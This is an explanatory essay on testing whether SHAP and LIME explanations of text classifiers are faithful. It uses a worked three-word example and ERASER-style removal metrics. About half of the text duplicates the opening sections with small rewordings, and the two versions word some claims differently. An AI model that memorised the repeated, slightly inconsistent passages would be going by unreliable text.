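# Testing whether SHAP and LIME explanations of text classifiers are faithful by removing or changing words

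## What SHAP and LIME say about a text classifier

A text classifier takes a text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. Given a film review, it might return 0.95 for "negative" and 0.05 for "positive". Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a particular review got 0.95.

A feature attribution method gives each input feature, here each word or token, a number for its contribution to one prediction, such as +0.3 for one word, −0.1 for another, and close to zero for most of the rest. SHAP and LIME are two of the best-known attribution methods. Both are post-hoc, meaning they run after training and are separate from the classifier. Both can work using only the classifier's outputs on texts the method supplies, so they apply to almost any classifier. However, the scores come from a second, much simpler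 model fitted to the classifier, and this simpler model can misrepresent the original.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. For one post, however, LIME's highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were labeled "atheism". LIME's scores helped reveal that the classifier had picked up a quirk of the dataset, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

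That diagnosis is only as reliable as the scores behind it. If LIME had ranked "Posting" highest by accident, the developers would have tried to fix the wrong thing. The usual check is to remove the high-scoring words and see whether the classifier's output changes as the scores predict. Anyone running or judging that check needs to know what the scores mean, and LIME and SHAP scores mean slightly different things.

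### How LIME scores words

LIME is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It makes many damaged copies of one text, records what the classifier does with each, and fits a linear model to the results. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default software closely enough to follow it by hand:

1. List the distinct words of the text; call their number $d$. Draw a number $s$ at random between 1 and $d$, pick $s$ of the words at random, and delete every copy of each. Do this 5,000 times.
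2. Submit each damaged text to the classifier and record the probability of the label in question.
3. Give each damaged text a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence (1) or absence (0) of each word.
5. Read off the coefficients. The coefficient of a word is its LIME score.

The weight in step 3 is

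$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width, 0.25 by default (the software multiplies distances by 100 and so writes it as 25). Only the number of deleted words enters the formula. It makes no difference whether the deletions took out "terrible" or "the".

LIME gives a weight of 0.98 to a copy with a tenth of its words removed, 0.50 to one with half removed, and 0.02 to one with nine tenths removed. Since step 1 draws the number of deletions evenly, the average copy is missing about half of its distinct words. LIME's "local" explanation is therefore based on a wide range of texts, many of which no reviewer would write.

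The regression in step 4 is a ridge regression, which adds a small penalty for large coefficients. With 5,000 samples and a few dozen distinct words, the penalty hardly matters. The cap on the number of words in an explanation matters more for testing. In the original design, Ribeiro and colleagues set this cap at $K$ words so that people can take the explanation in. A selection step picks the $K$ words, the regression runs on those alone, and the remaining words get no score. A test that removes the top 20% of words from a long review may therefore run out of ranked words if LIME returned only ten.

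Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME produces sensible results in some simple cases where the correct result is known. If a classifier only checks whether one given word is present, that word's coefficient approaches 1 and all the others approach 0 as the number of samples grows. For a linear classifier built on TF-IDF values (word counts scaled up for words that are rare in the wider collection), and with a very wide kernel, a word's LIME score is about 1.36 times the product of the classifier's weight for the word and the word's TF-IDF value. These are useful sanity checks, but the proofs cover only linear models and small decision trees, which people rarely need LIME to explain. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves warn that a classifier may be so non-linear, even near the text being explained, that no linear explanation of it is faithful.

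### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Its starting point is a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the participants. In the text version the participants are the words, and the proceeds $v(S)$ are the classifier's output when only the words in the set $S$ are present. With $N$ the set of all $n$ words, the Shapley value of word $i$ is

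$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The formula describes starting from a text with every word absent and putting the words back one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of word $i$ is the change in the output when $i$ goes in, averaged over all possible orders. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the words in $S$ went in before $i$.

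Lundberg and Lee recommend this average because it is the only additive scoring rule with three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output with everything absent (local accuracy). A feature missing from the original input gets zero (missingness). If the classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score cannot fall (consistency). The rule is unique only for a given definition of $v(S)$, and it is not obvious how to define $v(S)$ for text.

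There is also the matter of cost. A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets, which for 20 words is already more than a million calls to the classifier. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, gets round this with a regression much like LIME's. It fits a linear model to the outputs for subsets of the words, with no penalty term, and gives a subset that keeps $k$ of the $n$ words the weight

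$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

The full text and the empty text have infinite weight, so the fitted model has to match the classifier exactly at those two points. Regression determines the rest of the fit. Lundberg and Lee prove that a fit over all subsets returns the exact Shapley values. The software fits only a random sample of subsets, so it returns an estimate.

LIME and KernelSHAP both fit the same kind of regression to copies of the text with words deleted, and they differ mainly in how they weight those copies. The table below shows the total weight each method gives to all copies with a given number of deletions, for a text of ten distinct words. Each column has its own scale.

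| Words deleted (of 10) | LIME, default width | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

LIME gives a copy of the text less weight the more words are removed from it. KernelSHAP's weights are symmetrical, so a copy with only one word left gets the same weight as a copy with only one word removed.

To account for absent words, Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given only the words in $S$, which is an average over everything the rest of the text might have been. Nobody can compute this average for real language, so they assume that the features are independent of one another and that the model is roughly linear. An absent feature can then take a fixed stand-in value. For a bag-of-words classifier, whose input is a list of word counts, that value is zero. This amounts to deleting the word,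 as LIME also does.

A classifier that takes tokens in sequence has no word count to set to zero, so a word must be either deleted, which closes up the gap, or replaced with a placeholder. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish three meanings of absence that are all used under the name "Shapley value". To remove "dull" from "the acting was dull", a conditional version averages the output over words that could plausibly fill the slot given the rest of the sentence. A marginal version fills the slot with material from other texts, whether or not it fits. A single-reference version always inserts the same filler. All three give legitimate Shapley values, but the values can differ.

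Sarpong and Commey's smallest example is a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Compared with a reference input of (0, 0), each feature gets a score of one half. Compared with (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, even though the model and the prediction are the same. They reasonably conclude that a Shapley value is underdetermined if it is reported without its definition of absence.

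### Three words worked through

In an invented example, a text consists of the words "dull", "lifeless" and "film". The classifier returns these probabilities of "negative" for each subset of these words.

| Words present | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| film | 0.50 |
| dull | 0.90 |
| lifeless | 0.80 |
| dull, film | 0.90 |
| lifeless, film | 0.80 |
| dull, lifeless | 0.95 |
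| dull, lifeless, film | 0.95 |

Adding "film" never changes the output, so its Shapley value is 0. In half of the possible orders, "dull" is added before "lifeless" and raises the output by 0.40. In the other half, it is added after "lifeless" and raises the output by only 0.15, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.275. Likewise, "lifeless" raises the output by 0.30 when it is added before "dull" and by 0.05 when it is added after, which averages to 0.175. The three values sum to 0.45, the difference between the output with none of the words (0.50) and with all three (0.95).

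If we fit a linear model as LIME does, but without the ridge penalty and with equal weight on all eight texts, each word's coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. This gives 0.925 − 0.650 = 0.275 for "dull", 0.875 − 0.700 = 0.175 for "lifeless", and zero for "film". These coefficients equal the Shapley values here only because there is no interaction among all three words. In general, equal weights produce the Banzhaf value, a different quantity from game theory.

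The scores change when the weights favour texts close to the original. If each deleted word divides a text's weight by nine, the fit gives 0.175 for "dull" and 0.075 for "lifeless". As the weights shift further towards the full text, the coefficients approach 0.15 and 0.05, the drops in the classifier's output from deleting one word and keeping the other two.

| Method | dull | lifeless | film |
|---|---|---|---|
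| Shapley value | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Linear fit, weight divided by 9 per deleted word | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Linear fit, weights concentrated near the full text | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| LIME's default sampling and width (many samples, no penalty) | about 0.25 | about 0.15 | about 0.04 |

In the last row, "film" gets a score of about 0.04 even though the classifier ignores it. LIME always deletes at least one word, so the full text has almost no effect on the fit. The only damaged copy that contains both "dull" and "lifeless" is the one without "film", and the regression attributes part of the overlap between the two adjectives to the absence of "film". The effect should be slight on a text of ordinary length, since Mardaoui and Garreau show that for simple classifiers of this kind, and with a wide kernel, stray scores shrink in proportion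 to the number of distinct words. On a short text, however, a low LIME score does not prove that the classifier used the word.

### Why the two can disagree without a bug

In a sense, every row of that table describes the same classifier correctly. "Dull" adds a lot when the text has no other negative word and much less when it has one. A single number per word cannot express both effects, so each method averages them, and the result depends on the weights.

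Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, turned this observation into a general framework. They write an explanation as the simple model $g$ that best approximates the classifier $f$ over a chosen neighbourhood of the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random alteration of the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution that supplies the alterations (the neighbourhood), and $\ell$ measures how far $g$ is from $f$ on the altered input. They show that eight common methods have this form. LIME and KernelSHAP both use a linear model, squared error and alterations that switch words off, so they differ in $\mathcal{Z}$. Occlusion, which deletes one feature at a time, also has this form, with a narrower neighbourhood than either.

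This leads to a result they call a "no free lunch" theorem. If an explanation fits the classifier well over one neighbourhood, but the classifier is not itself as simple as the explanation, there is always another neighbourhood where the explanation's worst error is at least as large as the gap between the classifier and the best simple model of it. In the three-word text, the Shapley value of 0.275 implies that deleting "dull" from the full text lowers the score by 0.275, but it actually lowers it by 0.15. The narrow fit gets that deletion right, but it implies that adding "dull" to an empty text raises the score by 0.15, when it actually raises it by 0.40.

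The exception is a classifier that is linear in the presence of words, because each word then has the same effect in every context and the choice of neighbourhood doesn't matter. Disagreement between LIME and SHAP on a given text can therefore be a sign that words interact there, provided that the two runs match in every other respect, which is a demanding condition. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods, by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, and they point out that many such comparisons used methods that computed different quantities.

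Han and colleagues also explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on World Health Organization data about life expectancy, then altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest and measured how far the prediction moved (with a good explanation, it should move little). When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion were among the best methods. When they added random noise instead, two gradient-based methods did best. The pattern held for top-ranked features and on a second dataset, of credit applications. Both datasets are tables of numbers, so the result does not transfer directly to text, where one cannot add a little noise to a word. But I think a test on text will still favour the explainer whose neighbourhood most resembles the test's own alterations, because this follows from the framework and not from the data.

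## What SHAP and LIME say about a text classifier

A text classifier takes a text and returns a probability for each label in a fixed set. Given a film review, it might return 0.95 for "negative" and 0.05 for "positive". Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a particular review got 0.95 for "negative".

A feature attribution method gives each input feature, here each word or token, a number for its contribution to one prediction, such as +0.3 for one word, −0.1 for another, and close to zero for most of the rest. SHAP and LIME are two of the best-known attribution methods. Both are post-hoc, meaning they run after training and are separate from the classifier. Both can work using only the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, so they apply to almost any classifier. However, the scores come from a second,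 much simpler model fitted to the classifier, and this model can differ from the classifier in how it uses the words.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. For one post, however, LIME's highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were labeled "atheism". LIME's scores helped reveal that the classifier had picked up a quirk of the dataset, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

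That diagnosis depends on the scores being accurate. If "Posting" had scored highest by accident, the developers would have fixed the wrong thing. The usual check is to remove the high-scoring words and see whether the classifier's output changes as the scores imply. Running or judging that check requires knowing what the scores mean, and LIME and SHAP scores mean slightly different things.

### How LIME scores words

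LIME is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It makes many damaged copies of one text, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default software closely enough to follow it by hand:

1. List the distinct words of the text; call their number $d$. Draw a number $s$ at random between 1 and $d$, pick $s$ of the words at random, and delete every copy of each. Do this 5,000 times.
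2. Submit each damaged text to the classifier and record the probability of the label in question.
3. Give each damaged text a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence (1) or absence (0) of each word.
5. Read off the coefficients. The coefficient of a word is its LIME score.

The weight in step 3 is

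$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width, 0.25 by default (the software multiplies distances by 100 and so writes it as 25). Only the number of deleted words enters the formula. It makes no difference whether the deletions took out "terrible" or "the".

LIME gives a weight of 0.98 to a copy that has lost a tenth of its words, 0.50 to one that has lost half, and 0.02 to one that has lost nine tenths. Step 1 is equally likely to choose any number of deletions, so the average copy has lost about half of its distinct words. LIME's "local" neighborhood is therefore wide, and much of it consists of texts that no reviewer would write.

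The regression in step 4 is a ridge regression, which adds a small penalty for large coefficients. With 5,000 samples and a few dozen distinct words, the penalty has little effect. The limit on the number of words in the explanation matters more for testing. In the original design, Ribeiro and colleagues cap the explanation at $K$ words so that people can understand it. A selection step picks the $K$ words and the regression then runs on those alone, so the remaining words get no score. If LIME returned only ten words, a test that removes the top 20% of words in a long review may run out of ranked words.

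Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME gives sensible answers in some simple cases where the right answer is already known. If a classifier only checks whether one given word is present, that word's coefficient approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, and all the others approach 0. For a linear classifier built on TF-IDF values (word counts scaled up for words that are rare in the wider collection), and with a very wide kernel, a word's LIME score is about 1.36 times the product of the classifier's weight for the word and the word's TF-IDF value. These are useful sanity checks, but the proofs cover only linear models and small decision trees, which people rarely need LIME to explain. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves warn that a classifier may be so non-linear, even among texts close to the original, that no linear explanation of it is faithful.

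### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Its starting point is a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the participants. In the text version the participants are the words, and the proceeds $v(S)$ are the classifier's output when only the words in the set $S$ are present. With $N$ the set of all $n$ words, the Shapley value of word $i$ is

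$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Suppose a text starts with every word absent and the words are put back one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of word $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is put back, taken over all possible orders. The fraction with the factorials in the formula is the probability that exactly the words in $S$ were put back before $i$.

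Lundberg and Lee recommend this average because it is the only additive scoring rule with three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output with everything absent (local accuracy). A feature missing from the original input gets zero (missingness). If the classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score cannot fall (consistency). The rule is unique only once someone has decided what $v(S)$ means, and for text that decision is not obvious.

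There is also the matter of cost. A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets, which for 20 words is already more than a million calls to the classifier. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, gets round this with a regression much like LIME's. It fits a linear model to the outputs for subsets of the words, with no penalty term, and gives a subset that keeps $k$ of the $n$ words the weight

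$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

The full text and the empty text have infinite weight, so the fitted model must match the classifier exactly at those two points. The regression determines the rest of the fit. Lundberg and Lee prove that fitting all subsets gives exactly the Shapley values. The software fits only a random sample of subsets, so it returns an estimate.

LIME and KernelSHAP fit the same kind of regression to copies of the text with words deleted, and differ mainly in how they weight those copies. For a text of ten distinct words, the total weight on all copies with a given number of deletions is as follows, with each column on its own scale.

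| Words deleted (of 10) | LIME, default width | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

LIME gives a copy of the text less weight the more words it is missing. KernelSHAP's weights are symmetrical, so a copy with one word left counts as much as a copy with one word removed.

Lundberg and Lee handle absent words by defining $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given only the words in $S$, averaged over everything the rest of the text might have been. Nobody can compute this average exactly for real language, so they simplify by assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear. An absent feature can then take a fixed stand-in value. For a bag-of-words classifier, whose input is a list of word counts, the natural stand-in is a count of zero. This amounts to deleting the word, as LIME also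 does.

A classifier that takes tokens in sequence has no word count to set to zero, so removing a word means either deleting it, which closes up the gap, or replacing it with a placeholder. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish three meanings of absence used to define Shapley values. If "dull" is absent from "the acting was dull", a conditional version averages the output over words that could plausibly fill the slot given the rest of the sentence. A marginal version fills the slot with material from other texts, whether or not it fits. A single-reference version always inserts the same filler. All three produce legitimate Shapley values, but the values can differ.

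Their smallest example is a model whose output is the product of two features, both equal to 1. With a reference input of (0, 0), each feature has a Shapley value of one half. With a reference input of (1, 0), the first has a value of 0 and the second has a value of 1, even though the model and the prediction are the same. A Shapley value is therefore an incomplete result without a stated definition of what it means for a feature to be absent.

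### Three words worked through

In an invented example, a text consists of the words "dull", "lifeless" and "film", and a classifier returns these probabilities of "negative" for each subset of the words.

| Words present | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| film | 0.50 |
| dull | 0.90 |
| lifeless | 0.80 |
| dull, film | 0.90 |
| lifeless, film | 0.80 |
| dull, lifeless | 0.95 |
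| dull, lifeless, film | 0.95 |

Adding "film" never changes the output, so its Shapley value is 0. In half of the possible orders, "dull" is added before "lifeless" and raises the output by 0.40. In the other half, it is added after "lifeless" and raises the output by only 0.15, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.275. Similarly, "lifeless" raises the output by 0.30 when added before "dull" and by 0.05 when added after it, which averages to 0.175. The three values sum to 0.45, the increase in output from 0.50 to 0.95.

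If we fit a linear model as LIME does, but without the ridge penalty and with equal weight on all eight texts, the coefficient of a word is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. This is 0.925 − 0.650 = 0.275 for "dull", 0.875 − 0.700 = 0.175 for "lifeless", and zero for "film". These coefficients match the Shapley values. Equal weights produce the Banzhaf value, another quantity from game theory, which can differ from the Shapley value but equals it here because the only interaction in the table is between two words.

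The coefficients change when the weights favour texts close to the original. If every deleted word divides a text's weight by nine, the fit gives 0.175 for "dull" and 0.075 for "lifeless". As the weights favour the full text more strongly, the coefficients approach 0.15 and 0.05, the drops caused by deleting one word and keeping the other two.

| Method | dull | lifeless | film |
|---|---|---|---|
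| Shapley value | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Linear fit, weight divided by 9 per deleted word | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Linear fit, weights concentrated near the full text | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| LIME's default sampling and width (many samples, no penalty) | about 0.25 | about 0.15 | about 0.04 |

In the last row, "film" gets a score of about 0.04 even though the classifier ignores it. LIME always deletes at least one word, so the full text has almost no effect on the fit. The only altered copy that contains both "dull" and "lifeless" is the one without "film", so the regression attributes part of the overlap between the two adjectives to the absence of "film". The effect should be slight on a text of ordinary length, since Mardaoui and Garreau show that, for simple classifiers of this kind and a wide kernel, such scores shrink as the number of distinct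 words grows. Still, a small LIME score on a short text doesn't prove that the classifier used the word.

### Why the two can disagree without a bug

"Dull" adds a lot when the text has no other negative word and much less when it has one. Each method gives a word only one number, so it averages the two effects, and the weights determine how much each effect counts.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, turned this observation into a general framework. They write an explanation as the simple model $g$ that best approximates the classifier $f$ over a chosen neighbourhood of the input $x_0$:

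$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random alteration of the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution that supplies the alterations (the neighbourhood), and $\ell$ measures how far $g$ is from $f$ on the altered input. They show that eight common methods have this form. In LIME and KernelSHAP, the simple model is linear, the loss is squared error and the alteration switches words off, so the two methods differ in $\mathcal{Z}$. Occlusion, which deletes one feature at a time, belongs to the same family but has a narrower neighbourhood than either.

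A "no free lunch" theorem follows from this. If an explanation fits the classifier well in one neighbourhood, and the classifier is not itself as simple as the explanation, there is always another neighbourhood where the explanation's worst error is at least as large as the gap between the classifier and the best simple model of it. In the three-word text, for example, the Shapley value of 0.275 implies that deleting "dull" from the full text will lower the score by 0.275, but the deletion lowers it by only 0.15. The narrow fit gets that deletion right, but it implies that adding "dull" to an empty text would raise the score by 0.15, when it actually raises it by 0.40.

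The exception is a classifier that is linear in the presence of words. A word then has the same effect in every context, so the choice of neighbourhood doesn't matter. Disagreement between LIME and SHAP on a given text can therefore indicate that words interact there, provided that the two runs match in every other respect, which is a strong condition. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods, by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also point out that reported disagreements often compare methods that compute different quantities.

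Han and colleagues also explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on World Health Organization data about life expectancy. They then altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest and measured how far the prediction moved, which should be little if the explanation is good. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion were among the best methods. When they added random noise instead, two gradient-based methods did best. The pattern held for top-ranked features and on a second dataset, of credit applications. Both datasets are tables of numbers, and nobody can add a little noise to a word, so testers of text classifiers can learn very little from which methods did best. But a test on text also favours the explainer whose neighbourhood most resembles the test's alterations.

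Different classifiers can also produce the same scores. A second classifier that also ignores "film" might return 0.775 for "dull" alone, 0.675 for "lifeless" alone and 0.95 for both. Its Shapley values are 0.275, 0.175 and 0, the same as before, although the effects of the two adjectives do not overlap in this classifier. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes much further, arguing that a single local explanation reveals nothing tangible about a complex model unless one can also assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs.

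### What to fix before running a test

A test compares the scores with the classifier's behaviour, so the scores must stay fixed. Several choices affect them, and whoever runs the test should make these choices before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to keep adjusting an explainer until it passes.

SHAP and LIME scores depend on the units into which the text is divided. Many neural classifiers split words into subword tokens, so "lifeless" might enter the model as "life" and "less". Suppose that neither fragment alone counts as evidence for the classifier. With four units instead of three, the Shapley value of "dull" rises from 0.275 to 0.317, although nothing about "dull" has changed. The two fragments get 0.067 each, or 0.133 together, compared with 0.175 for the whole word. Repeated words raise a similar problem. By default, LIME deletes all copies of a word at once and returns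 one score, while an explainer that works by position scores each copy separately. A fair comparison needs the same units for both explainers and for the removal tests.

The scores also depend on which output they explain. LIME normally uses the probability, but some people prefer the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, because they don't compress changes near 0 or 1. In log-odds, the Shapley values of "dull" and "lifeless" are 1.88 and 1.07. Their order is the same as before, but their ratio is different. On a longer text, the order can change too.

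Both LIME and KernelSHAP draw random subsets, so two runs on the same text with different random seeds give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued early on that LIME users should not overlook this uncertainty. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times at its default settings on a Yelp review of 35 distinct words, with a small decision tree as the classifier. The coefficients varied around the values their theory predicts, and those of the words that decided the prediction were clearly separate from the rest. This result is encouraging for easy cases, but their mathematical guarantee does not help in choosing a sample count, because at the default kernel width the number of samples it requires contains a factor above $10^{69}$. Han and colleagues add that, as far as they know, LIME implementations do not hold back any samples to check the fit, so a model fitted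 to few samples can fit the noise.

Running each explanation with several seeds, and again with a much larger sample, shows how much random sampling affects it. If the top five words change from run to run, a removal test on any single run partly measures sampling noise.

Kernel width is the LIME setting with the least guidance, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the coefficient of the word "came" is negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so a setting that most users never change determines whether the word counts for or against the label. KernelSHAP has no width to set, but it does need a stated definition of what it means for a word to be absent.

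### Faithfulness, plausibility and the premise of removal

Most people who saw high scores on "dull" and "lifeless" would readily accept those words as reasons for a negative label. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this quality plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model relied on. An explanation can easily have one quality without the other. "Posting" is an absurd reason for calling a text atheist, but if the classifier relied on it, an explanation that ranks it first is faithful and implausible. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. A judge who sees such an explanation of a prediction about reoffending may act on reasoning that the model never used.

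Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation matches the model, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, but the highlights would not show how the model works. Lundberg and Lee used user studies to support SHAP, reporting that its values agree better with human intuition. Jacovi and Goldberg list their paper among those that blur the distinction between agreeing with human intuition and being faithful to the model.

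They also object to treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. An explanation compresses the model, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. A method might do well enough on film reviews and poorly on question answering.

Removal tests are meant to measure faithfulness without relying on human judgment. All of them, including the commonly used comprehensiveness and sufficiency measures, assume that a model's output should change when words it relied on are removed and stay the same when other words are removed. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this to what they call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and each part contributes independently of the rest. They decline to endorse the assumption and only report that researchers use it.

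The three-word text shows why they are wary. Deleting "lifeless" from the full text lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.90, so a tester might conclude that the classifier barely used the word. If "dull" has already been deleted, however, deleting "lifeless" lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.50. Each word has a smaller effect while the other is present. A change in output is also ambiguous, because a text with words missing may be unlike anything in the training data, which alone can change the output.

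## Scoring an explanation by removing words

Most removal tests follow the same steps:

1. Run the classifier on the full text and note the label it predicts. Track the probability of that label throughout, even if a shortened text gets a different label.
2. Rank the words by their explanation scores for that label, highest first.
3. Remove the top-ranked word or words, then the next ones, without putting any back.
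4. After each removal, subtract the new probability from the probability for the full text.
5. Average these falls over the steps, and then over many texts.

The ranking should use signed scores. A word with a large negative score counts against the label, so removing it should raise the label's probability. Ranking by absolute size will remove such words early, and the resulting rises in probability will cancel some of the falls. The explanation must also be for the predicted label. When a text is misclassified, an explanation of the correct label gives little information about the predicted label's probability.

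### From images to the ERASER benchmark

The procedure comes from work on image classifiers. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted to compare heatmaps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. They replaced small squares of the image with random pixel values, starting with the square that the heatmap ranked highest. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times because the replacements were random. Their summary score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

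$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements, and $f$ is the output for the predicted label. Samek and colleagues average the result over all images. A good heatmap makes the plot of output against replacements drop steeply, which leaves a large area above the curve.

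DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought this idea into a benchmark for text. ERASER consists of seven datasets, ranging from film reviews to reports of clinical trials, in which people have marked the passages that support the correct label. Comparing an explanation with these passages measures its plausibility. For faithfulness the benchmark has two other measures. If $f(x)$ is the probability of the predicted label for text $x$, and $r_k$ is the set of the $k$ top-ranked tokens, they are

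$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r_k)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the top tokens are removed, and a high value means they mattered. Sufficiency is the fall when only the top tokens remain, and a low value means they were enough for the prediction. Either can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the classifier became more confident in its prediction after losing the words the explanation ranked highest.

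Both formulas need a value of $k$. DeYoung and colleagues set it to the average length of the passages people marked in each dataset. They also offer an AOPC version that uses the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and averages the drops. This version takes eleven classifier calls per text: one for the full text and five for each measure.

These percentages remove very different numbers of tokens from long and short texts. The film reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens, so the five bins remove about 8, 39, 77, 155 and 387 tokens. The e-SNLI dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, averages 16 tokens. There, 1% and 5% are both less than one token, so whether those bins remove anything depends on how the software rounds.

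### The three-word text

The classifier gives the full text a 0.95 probability of being "negative". SHAP ranks the words "dull", "lifeless" and "film" in that order, so the test removes "dull" first.

| Words removed | Words left | Probability of "negative" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | lifeless, film | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| dull, lifeless | film | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| all three | none | 0.50 | 0.45 |

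The average fall is 1.05 / 3 = 0.35, which is the AOPC for comprehensiveness. For sufficiency with $k = 1$, keeping only "dull" gives a probability of 0.90, a fall of 0.05. Removing "lifeless" before "dull" would give an AOPC of 0.317, and removing "film" first and "dull" second would give 0.20, so SHAP's order scores higher than either. Judging whether 0.35 is high requires comparing it with the AOPC of random orders or of the best possible order.

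### Same names, different calculations

The 0.35 above is an average over the three removals only. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) uses the same convention. Samek and colleagues and the ERASER formula also include the step before any removal, where the fall is always zero. Including it here gives 1.05 / 4 = 0.26. The extra zero barely changes the score with 100 replacements, but with ERASER's five bins it cuts the comprehensiveness score by a sixth.

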